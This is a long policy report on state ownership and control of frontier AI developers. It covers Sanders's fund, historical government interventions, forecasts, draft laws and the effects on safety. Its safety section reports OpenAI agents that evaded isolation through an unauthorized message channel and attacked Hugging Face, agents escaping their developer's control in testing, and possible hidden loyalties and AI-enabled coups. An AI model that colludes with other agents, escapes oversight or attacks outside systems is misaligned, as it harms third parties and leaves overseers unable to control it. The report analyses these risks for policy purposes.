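Even the smaller payments are optimistic, because a fund that may not sell shares can pay out only the dividends it receives. To pay dividends worth 5 percent of its market value, Anthropic would have to distribute $87.5 billion a year. Its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion, and it had an operating loss. Sanders told reporters that many AI firms are not yet profitable. His fund would also hold shares in profitable chipmakers and cloud businesses, but large American companies typically pay dividends of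 1 to 2 percent of their market value. At 1.5 percent, the yearly payment from his fund would be about $300 rather than $1,000.

A 5 percent stake would give the government little voting power. At Anthropic, because of the founders' 50.1 percent of the votes, 5 percent of the ordinary shares would carry about 2.5 percent of all votes, and a trust would still appoint most of the board. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints its directors, so a small shareholder could not choose one either. Nobody has said whether the shares OpenAI discussed would carry votes.

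### Would an owner go easy on its own companies?

Sanders makes two arguments for public ownership. He argues that AI developers built their models from the writing, art and computer code of millions of people, who should therefore share in the gains, as Alaskans share in the state's oil money. He also wants the public to be able to stop developments that harm it, such as mass layoffs. The public could share in the gains without voting rights in the companies, but it would need those rights to block harmful decisions.

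Critics reply that the government would regulate AI companies more gently if it owned shares in them. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security in June, Schneier and Nathan Sanders say they expect the government would relax rules, tolerate the exploitation of workers and users, and suppress competition, because each of these could raise the value of its shares. They also think AI billionaires accept the idea because they expect favorable policies in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, likewise suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses.

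The Atomic Energy Commission is an American warning about the conflict of interest in having one agency promote and police the same industry. More recently, Sandler's *State Capitalism in America* reports, federal departments that took stakes in companies promised to use state power to raise their value. The U.S. Steel agreement also favors the industry. According to S&P Global, it bars the company from selling steel on the spot market at an average price below 85 percent of a market index. That protects other steelmakers from a price war at the expense of steel buyers.

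The larger the stake, the stronger the temptation would be. If a safety order cut Anthropic's share price by 10 percent, a government that owned 5 percent of the company would lose $8.75 billion on paper. That is about a tenth of a percent of its yearly spending, and a president would hardly notice. If such an order cut the value of Sanders's whole fund by 10 percent, the fund would lose $700 billion, and the payment to every American would eventually fall by about $100 a year. Officials would have to explain the smaller checks to voters. Even a small stake could sway the people who manage it, or a president who likes to boast about his investments.

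The bill addresses this by freeing the government's directors from the duty to make money. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when that harms other shareholders, who could not sue them for it. American Action Forum objects that such directors would pursue political aims at the company's expense. This objection and Schneier's cannot both fully apply to the same director, but a fund's directors could shift from one fault to the other as presidents and commissioners changed. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has struck down limits on the president's power to dismiss the heads of two other agencies. Both had a single head, so the Court could rule differently on a seven-member commission, but the commissioners' independence is less secure than the bill suggests.

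Government ownership across the whole industry could also reduce competition. Federal law prohibits one person from being a director of two competing companies, because competitors with the same director may stop competing. The Sanders bill would put different people on each board, but they would all represent the same owner and the same goals. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors' conduct. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban, since directors with the same instructions would tend to vote the same way without conspiring.

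### Does a small stake turn into control?

R Street, where Adam Thierer has made the general case against state control of AI, argues that even minority government holdings become tools of political control. Its best example is the carmaker Renault. In April 2015 the French government owned 15 percent of the company and wanted long-term shareholders to have double votes, as a new law allowed. Renault's board proposed keeping one vote per share. The government spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its holding to almost 20 percent and defeated the proposal.

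R Street also cites the aircraft maker Airbus. When its A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule in 2006, the French president and the German chancellor bargained over how to divide the job cuts between their countries. R Street worries more about AI than about cars or aircraft because AI produces text that people use to form beliefs, and a government with influence inside the company might try to shape that text.

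These cases prove less about a 5 percent stake than R Street suggests. France's stake in Renault was four times that size by the time of the vote, and a law doubled its votes. Governments created Airbus together and regarded it as a shared national project. The US government's vetoes at U.S. Steel come from the terms of a single share, not the size of its holding.

The government can also press a company before it owns any of it. In August 2025, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, two weeks before the government agreed to take its stake. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline without owning any shares in the company. If the government sought golden shares in AI developers, it would matter whether its veto rights covered the release of a model. Such a veto could be clearer than the export-control letter if its terms were published,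 but it could also leave the decision to one president's judgment, as U.S. Steel's charter does.

In June, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed government ownership of any kind. He warned that nationalization would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward", as Lichtenberg reported. Trump endorsed government stakes a few hours later.

### Non-voting shares, taxes and public models

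Kalash thinks the government can profit from AI companies without controlling them. He proposes a separate, passive fund and would bar any preference in public contracts and any exemption from antitrust or liability law. If public money supports a company, he would have the state ask in return for something useful in a collapse, such as safety documents held by a third party. Non-voting shares would answer most of R Street's objection, but the state would still have an interest in a higher share price. It would also give up the power to block company decisions, which is what Sanders wants most.

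Taxes would also raise money without putting officials on company boards. Roll Call reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in a June essay that taxes on relevant companies or higher capital gains taxes could pay for income support if AI displaces many workers. Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centers use. The corporate income tax already takes 21 percent of a company's profits, though a company without profits owes almost nothing. The government could collect an energy tax now, whereas a stake would let it share in a rise in a company's value long before the company made a profit.

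Taxes do not fully avoid the conflict of interest. Schneier and Nathan Sanders say that Norway's government has been slow to act on climate change because its sovereign wealth fund owns shares in oil companies. But Norway earns far more from its 78 percent tax on oil companies' profits, and from the large parts of the oil fields it owns directly, than from the fund's oil shares. A government that came to rely on a heavy AI tax might protect the industry for the same reason. The energy tax is less exposed to this problem, because it can discourage the growth it taxes.

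Their other suggestion is a public model that competes with private ones. Swiss universities and public researchers built one called Apertus on publicly owned computers with appropriately licensed data. It does not seriously compete with the best American models on performance, but its makers have been far more open about how they built it. A stronger public model could give people an alternative when private companies set bad terms. But it would give the government no say over what those companies release, and keeping it near the frontier would cost the public many billions of dollars a year.

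## How governments are likely to treat frontier AI developers

By December 2026, no plan for public ownership of AI companies had become law or a signed deal, so past government actions against powerful companies are a better guide to what governments may do next. The comparison below measures the time from the day the government publicly acted (in antitrust cases, the day it sued) to the first binding effect on the company.

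| Case | Worry | Power used | Check on it | Time to effect | What the company gave up | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell break-up, 1974–84 | Monopoly | Antitrust suit, consent decree | Courts, which approved it | 9 years | 22 local telephone companies | More invention by others; later mergers |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Spread of the bomb | Act of Congress | Courts, on compensation | 5 months | Right to own nuclear material and most plants | Private reactors allowed from 1954 |
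| Steel mills, 1952 | Wartime strike | Presidential order without a statute | Supreme Court, which struck it down | Hours | Control for 55 days | A 53-day strike |
| Microsoft, 1998–2002 | Monopoly | Antitrust suit | Appeals court, which set aside a break-up | 4 years | Exclusionary contracts, secret interfaces | Rivals later won the browser market |
| Google search, 2020–25 | Monopoly | Antitrust suit | Trial judge, who refused a break-up | 5 years | Exclusive deals, some search data | Appeals by both sides |
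| Nexperia, 2025 | Technology leaving Europe | Emergency order under a 1952 law | None beforehand | Same day | Freedom to move assets; a court suspended its chief | Chinese export ban, chip shortage |
| Ant, Alibaba and ByteDance, 2020–23 | Financial risk, monopoly, politics | Supervision, fines, 1% state shares | None independent | 1 day (Ant), under 4 months (Alibaba) | Ant's listing, Jack Ma's control, a board seat at ByteDance's subsidiary | Fewer start-ups; softer tone from 2023 |
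| Anthropic's designation, 2026 | Supplier's limits on military use | Presidential order, procurement laws | Two courts, which disagreed | Hours to 4 days | Pentagon business | Rivals accepted "lawful use" terms |
| Anthropic's export order, 2026 | Hacking ability in foreign hands | Export-control letter | No court ruled | Under 5 hours | Two models for up to 18 days; early access for government testers | OpenAI limited its next release on request |

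### Patterns and exceptions

Governments usually bargain with a company before they take anything from it. The Dutch ministry talked with Nexperia for almost two years before its emergency order, and the Pentagon exchanged draft contracts with Anthropic for months. On September 29, 2026, President Trump reached a deal with most of the industry at once, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence that he called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies agreed to police themselves, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord also mentions future "laws or regulations", so the government could impose stricter terms later.

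The telephone takeover of 1918 was an exception. The strike used to justify it had already been called off when President Wilson took control, and AT&T negotiated its generous contract afterwards. There is also little evidence about what happens when bargaining fails permanently. No government in the nine cases permanently took a thriving private business from unwilling owners, since in 1946 Congress mostly took over plants that the government had built.

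The Bell case is the only strong evidence that security agencies protect monopolies they find useful. The Defense Department helped AT&T keep its equipment maker in 1956 but failed to prevent the company's break-up in the 1980s. Anthropic is the obvious exception, because the military relied on Claude and excluded it anyway. But the military did not act as one customer. In June 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic reportedly had half a dozen engineers working on offensive cyber operations at the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Both cases fit the narrower rule that security agencies protect suppliers who accept their terms.

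Governments do not always punish defiance faster than dominance. Anthropic lost government customers within hours of refusing a contract term, while American antitrust cases took four to nine years. But China fined Alibaba for monopoly conduct in under four months, and the European Commission took less than six months to order Google to open Android to rival AI assistants. The export order was the fastest measure, and it did not begin with a refusal, although officials later accused Anthropic of one.

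The legal route helps explain how quickly a government acts against a company. A measure takes effect within hours or days if an official can impose it and leave the company to sue afterwards, but takes years if a judge must agree first. American officials use the quick route for security concerns and the slow one for monopoly cases, so a frontier developer that worries them on security grounds should expect quick measures even if it has been cooperative.

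Governments often use emergency powers faster than courts can review them. The Dutch minister suspended his order, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew his, before any judge had ruled on whether they were lawful. But courts can act quickly when a company sues at once. A trial judge ruled against Truman's steel seizure in three weeks, and Judge Lin blocked the February measures against Anthropic in four. An AI developer has a particular reason to settle rather than litigate, because its best model may be outdated before a court rules.

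### Limits of the comparison

The nine cases were selected because a government acted. A list of powerful companies that governments left alone would be much longer, so the comparison suggests how states intervene but not how often. Seven of the nine cases are American. Two involve the same company and the same administration within four months, so they hardly count as independent evidence.

No earlier company had a capability like that of a frontier AI developer. AT&T controlled wires that anyone could see. In 1946 the government already had the dangerous knowledge about atomic energy, whereas in 2026 officials learned of weaknesses in internet cryptography because two companies chose to tell them. Governments therefore have a stronger motive to take control than they had in most of the earlier cases, but control is also harder to achieve, as the comparison with atomic energy showed.

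### How the forecasts have fared

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He expected the leading laboratories to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps under contracts like Lockheed Martin's, and thought formal nationalization might not be necessary.

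*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four scenarios, one of which is a national project of this kind in which Washington also tries to gain control over AI development worldwide. The others are an internationally agreed halt, a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, and continued light regulation of private companies. Barnett and Scher thought light regulation would not last because governments would step in once AI mattered to armies and economies. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt.

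Aschenbrenner's forecast could still prove right, but events have mostly gone against it. The US government has not announced a merger of the laboratories, Anthropic sold shares to private investors in November 2026, and the September accord left the companies in charge of their own safety. Barnett and Scher's doubts about light regulation seem more justified after the events of June 2026.

Support for soft nationalization grew in 2024, partly in response to Aschenbrenner. Its proponents thought a single government project was unlikely in an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. They expected officials to add controls one at a time as security worries increased. The measures they listed included reporting requirements, approval of customers, licences for large training runs and government-appointed directors.

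This has been the most accurate of the early forecasts. Approved customer lists and early access for government testers both arrived in June 2026. But the forecast assumed too readily that officials would choose measures to fit a real security concern. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's stated concern about Anthropic was a pretext, though the appeals court in Washington accepted that concern for the designation it reviewed.

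In mid-2026, the Cairo Review predicted that the US government would tighten its control over AI companies in stages. It would first seek visibility into the companies through mandatory reporting, model testing and disclosure of large computing clusters. It would then move to conditional permission, giving officials a say over risky uses, trusted users and the release of model weights. After that, companies would develop some models in secret for the government, which would direct part of their computing capacity and give them priority for chips and power. The government would consider seizing the companies only if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

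The stages have overlapped instead. Officials were approving customers before Congress had imposed any general reporting duty, and Anthropic's engineers were already working inside the National Security Agency. The article also predicted that the Fable 5 dispute would lead to a more formal review of releases. This has partly happened, since officials finished a testing scheme in August but kept it voluntary and unpublished.

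One of its less obvious predictions was that cloud companies would become a kind of regulator, since developers depend on them for training and sales. Amazon's warning had set off the June order. Hegseth's attempted ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic would have used the same dependence. A government can therefore put pressure on a developer through the companies it depends on, without giving the developer any instructions.

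People who think an outright takeover is unlikely have been right so far. Their argument that American politicians were unlikely to give up their attachment to private enterprise has weakened, though. By mid-2026 a Republican administration held stakes in about 20 companies, and a Republican senator's draft bill listed nationalization as an option to study. Their argument that a takeover would be too expensive has become stronger since Anthropic's shares began trading.

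All these forecasts predicted more state control, but they differ on whether it ends in a single state-led project. If a government took custody of model weights or ordered the laboratories to pool their computers, that would be strong evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast. Neither had happened by December 2026.

### Control by statute

Congress could instead specify in law when the government may stop a model, so that officials do not have to stretch older laws. The companies have been asking for something like this. By July 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

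Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill in Congress, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. The bill would also override some state laws.

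Ackerman's claim that Anthropic wanted to let a model kill or injure up to 50 people is unfair, because the figure is a threshold for blocking a model and does not excuse smaller harms. The word "imminent" is the bigger problem, because testers can usually show before a release what a model can do, but not that anyone is about to use it for an attack.

The draft would also have protected Anthropic from another order like the one in June. On the public evidence, Lutnick could hardly have met the draft's test.

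Amodei's own proposal went much further six weeks later. In his November essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead, but argued for slowing down. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe the five rules he wants Congress to write:

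- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber and national-security risks and for loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run through a defined administrative process.
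- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.
- A qualified agency would hold back any model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

Parekh points out that the powers over training and capability together come close to a licence to train. The government could stop a model too capable for its safeguards even without an imminent danger, which the October draft would not allow. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can add to, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both positions but considers Anthropic's own safety standard woefully inadequate.

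Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version of the waiting period. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own essay on the same day as Amodei, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement.

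David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones cannot. Congress could exempt small developers by regulating only the most capable models. Safety advocates reply that smaller models which anyone can download and modify are dangerous too, so a rule that narrow would miss some of the risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should set its own pace and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. His objection applies better to voluntary promises than to a law administered by an outside agency.

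Another common objection is that American rules would let China win. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China as well, since Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. The size of this effect would depend on how much Chinese progress comes from copying American models.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by the magazine Reason in November, argues that the bill's wording would cover existing systems. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI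 that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but President Trump's veto can block any bill that lacks a two-thirds majority in each. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. A president who opposes new statutes can still use existing ones, as Trump did twice against Anthropic, so informal control is more likely than new laws over the next two years. Congress can move fast in a war, as it did over the telephones in 1918, but a wartime law might give officials far more power than Amodei has proposed.

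### What would make seizure more likely

The Cairo Review names four developments that could push the US government towards taking over a developer. They had reached different points by December 2026:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning. For hacking this has largely happened. Besides the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed jointly, unreleased Claude models found a new attack on the mathematics behind newer encryption standards, though VandeHei and Allen report that it needs an impractical amount of computing power.
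- Officials learn too late of a major training run or jump in capability, or cannot evaluate it themselves. Much of their information still depends on what companies volunteer.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access. The Pentagon has gone some way in the other direction by spreading its work among several suppliers.
- China achieves a breakthrough, or a rival combines frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the American lead.

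Governments have not seized AI developers because of their capabilities alone. The American takeovers of 1918 and 1952 both happened during a war and after a strike threat, so a war over Taiwan would probably change official attitudes more than another strong test result. The Nexperia case suggests that a government may also intervene in peacetime if it has evidence that managers are moving critical technology abroad. Officials who learned that a developer was about to send its model weights to another country would have a similar reason to act within hours.

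It would also be new for a developer to openly defy a government order. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a contract term, as any seller may, and in June it obeyed an order it thought mistaken. If a developer kept a model running after a lawful order to withdraw it, officials would have to choose between prosecuting its managers and replacing them.

The main obstacle to a government takeover of a leading AI developer is the price, and a financial collapse would remove it. The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, when both were close to failure, and kept control for well over a decade. It might do the same with a bankrupt AI developer whose models were used in hospitals, banks and government offices, and few shareholders would be able to resist.

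The United States and China could also push each other towards seizing their AI developers. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts take the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override security. Many American analysts regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalized. Each government might then treat the other's next measure as the start of a military project and respond with its own. A law allowing an agency to stop a training run would let Washington deal with a dangerous model without taking over the company, but it would do little to reduce the rivalry between the two countries.

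## What state intervention does to AI safety

Greater state control over an AI developer can make its models safer in some ways and more dangerous in others, because a measure against one danger can make another worse. Hostile governments may steal a model, customers may misuse it, and the model may act against its developer's wishes (researchers call this loss of control). The people in charge of a powerful model may also use it to take power for themselves.

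### Protecting model weights

Whoever steals a model's weights can retrain the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security for weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) said that no company had yet reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the top two levels would hold off a determined state, and Belfield expected that companies would need intelligence agencies' help to reach them. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model partly to protect its weights.

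Belfield writes that security at that level would mean citizenship rules, vetting of employees' finances and drug habits, limits on foreign travel, and windowless rooms where nobody may bring a personal phone. He expects such rules to slow research and make it much harder to recruit and keep staff. If only one company adopted them, it would lose staff to laxer rivals, and US law would not let it turn away non-citizens unless the government required it to.

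This is a good argument for a rule that binds every developer at once, but a weaker one for state ownership. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that the government could supply or require strong security at several private companies. State ownership doesn't guarantee security, since Klaus Fuchs took the secrets of the atomic bomb from a government laboratory.

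### Delaying a dangerous model

A government that can hold back a model gains time to test it and have its faults fixed, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A company can also delay its own release, but it may lose customers to competitors while it waits. A rule that covers every developer reduces this disadvantage because competitors have to wait too.

However, a company can still use a model that it withholds from customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment and predicts that the most capable systems will work first inside the companies that built them, largely on AI research. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could then influence the design of its successors. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental models, so a ban on releases would not have prevented the attack.

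Officials may not need entirely new laws to act earlier. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the European Union. They found that in most of these texts "deploy" could cover a company's own use of a model, though a court might read the word more narrowly.

### What developers would hide

If developers learn that a worrying test result can lead to a shutdown, they have a reason to test less, describe their results vaguely or keep their best models inside the company. Stix and colleagues already see a commercial reason to release less, because a company can use its strongest model to speed up its own research and stay ahead. Controls that apply only to released models would give companies another reason.

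When a state can fine a company for breaking its safety promises, the company has a reason to promise less. OpenAI's published safety rules offer some evidence of this. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, compared two sets of them. In its voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities and to work with outside testers, and these promises also cover models it uses only internally. In May 2026 it published a second framework to comply with California's AI safety law and an EU code. There OpenAI commits only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, and the rules mostly cover models it releases. California can penalize breaches of the second framework. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the narrower text. Even so, narrower promises may be worth more if a state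 can enforce them than broader ones that the company can rewrite.

States can also use their legal powers to uncover facts. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. On the state's account, the investigation obtained a total but little of the detail that would help prevent another incident.

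If the US government had responded to Anthropic and OpenAI's report of cryptographic weaknesses by taking their models away, other companies would have had good reason to keep such findings quiet.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Governments tend to classify work they consider vital to security, so fewer outsiders can point out mistakes, as happened at the Hanford plutonium plant. Belfield adds that secrecy contributed to Cold War panics such as the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", when Americans feared the Soviet Union was ahead. Too few people could check the claims, and the fear encouraged an arms race.

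The attack on Hugging Face shows the value of an outsider who can speak freely. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages through an unauthorized channel, and about 700 joined the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and reported it to law enforcement. If the agents had been part of a classified government project and had broken into another agency, the public might never have heard of it.

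But private ownership did not make OpenAI transparent. A team there noticed the agents' message board in May without understanding its significance, and the company disclosed nothing about the problem until July. A government inspector with access to the laboratory might have asked about the board earlier. Whoever owns a project, it needs someone who can see inside it, does not answer to its managers and is free to speak.

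### Use limits and departing researchers

Limits like those Anthropic refused to lift for the Pentagon restrain officials as well as ordinary customers. If the state removes them, only the law and the officials' own restraint remain. This will matter more as AI takes over government work, because a model trained to do whatever its user asks will not refuse an unlawful order, whereas a soldier or civil servant can.

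The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto still has merit, because managers who can add a limit to protect the public can also add one to protect themselves. Congress could enact Anthropic's two prohibitions, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that they would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied it.

State control might also drive away the researchers who best understand a model's faults. No government has taken over a frontier laboratory, so there is no direct evidence of this. Private companies lose such people too. Not For Private Gain reports significant turnover among OpenAI's safety staff, and says the head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. A state project with strict security would probably lose more of them than a private company does.

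Giving researchers real influence might persuade some to stay. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests copying a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a three-person panel hears an employee's technical objection. In an AI project, someone else could present the case to keep the objector anonymous. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of intellectual work.

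### Who commands the models

The most extreme danger is that a small group uses advanced AI to seize a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three ways in which AI could make this easier:

- Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into a model that testers would struggle to detect.
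- A few people could keep the strongest capabilities in fields such as weapons design or hacking to themselves.

The argument rests on reasoning about systems that do not yet exist, so nobody can say how likely such a coup is. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the research, lists heads of state and military officials among the most likely plotters, along with the leaders of AI projects. Intervention can therefore reduce the risk or increase it. Government auditors might discover that a company's chief executive had planted a hidden loyalty in its AI systems, but a president who controlled the only leading project could plant one with fewer people able to object.

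Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, rules on how governments may use advanced AI, and several independent suppliers for critical systems. Having several suppliers, as the Pentagon now does, makes a government less dependent on any one company, but it also lets the government more easily drop a supplier that objects to an order.

### More rivals or a single project

A break-up would increase the number of companies competing at the frontier. The burst of invention that followed the Bell break-up was good for the country, but a similar burst in frontier AI could bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time for safety work. Competition already weakens some safety promises. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

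Competition can also improve safety, as Forethought's researchers point out. Rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, and they build safer products if customers can tell the difference. For example, Amazon, which develops its own AI models, found the jailbreak in Fable 5, although it was also an investor in Anthropic.

Merging the American laboratories into one project would end the race between them, which Hastings-Woodhouse sees as the key advantage of a merger. The project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. Pooling the country's chips might also lengthen its lead over China, which would leave more time to slow down before the most dangerous step.

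Forethought doubts that this would work as planned. China might respond by merging its own laboratories and trying harder to steal American model weights. Bureaucracy could slow the American project. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead.

Barnett and Scher rated four scenarios on the dangers they consider greatest. One of these is "lock-in", in which harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a worldwide dictatorship.

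| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of two people who favour a halt. They think a national project would do better than private companies only at limiting misuse, because it could give fewer people access to dangerous models.

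Forethought's researchers also think a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. Their main reason is the concentration of power. A single project could have checks and balances, or let many companies sell access to its models, but its leaders could later abandon those rules. By contrast, a company with competitors has to keep selling useful products to survive.

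The two groups disagree about how likely loss of control is. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, so they worry more about who would command a single project. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if companies build superintelligence soon. Someone who agrees with them might accept a good deal of concentrated power in return for a pause, but would need to believe that the project would actually pause.

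Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies. Allies could share the cost and contribute resources such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chip factories, and British and Canadian researchers. The project would have to explain its plans to more people, which should make reckless decisions less likely. An adversary would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack. Belfield thinks the partnership would be less secure than a purely national project, though more secure than a corporate one.

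Its weak point is that the United States would probably make the final decisions. Allies could complain or withdraw, but that threat would be much weaker once the technology existed. Belfield himself notes that Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) has since explored a project run jointly by governments, but Forethought has no current plans to continue that work.

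### OpenAI's conversion and its safety terms

Two American states have already tried a narrower kind of intervention, writing safety duties into a developer's corporate structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and later raised money through a commercial subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is, and leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work.

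State attorneys general supervise charities, which gave them a say in the conversion. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains. Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan. The main safety terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

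- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings. Within a year, at least one other director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.
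- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs to support the mission.
- The company must report publicly on its progress each year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction of its own rights.

These terms let state officials monitor the company but leave the power to stop a model with the committee, so a president cannot use that power to punish a critic or favour a competitor. The arrangement works only if the committee is willing to act against the company's interests.

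Critics doubted this from the start. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the terms a substantial improvement on the original proposal but listed several weaknesses. The two boards had almost the same members, and an unpublished document from September 2024 defined the committee's powers. Two-thirds of the shareholders could dismiss up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve-month period. The nonprofit would receive extra shares if the company's share value rose tenfold within 15 years, which gave it a reason to prefer speed over caution.

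The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He reported no resistance from the company. His testimony is the best evidence against Weissman's view, but OpenAI has not published when or why the delays happened. The committee already had its authority in September 2024, so the delays may have come before the 2025 agreement.

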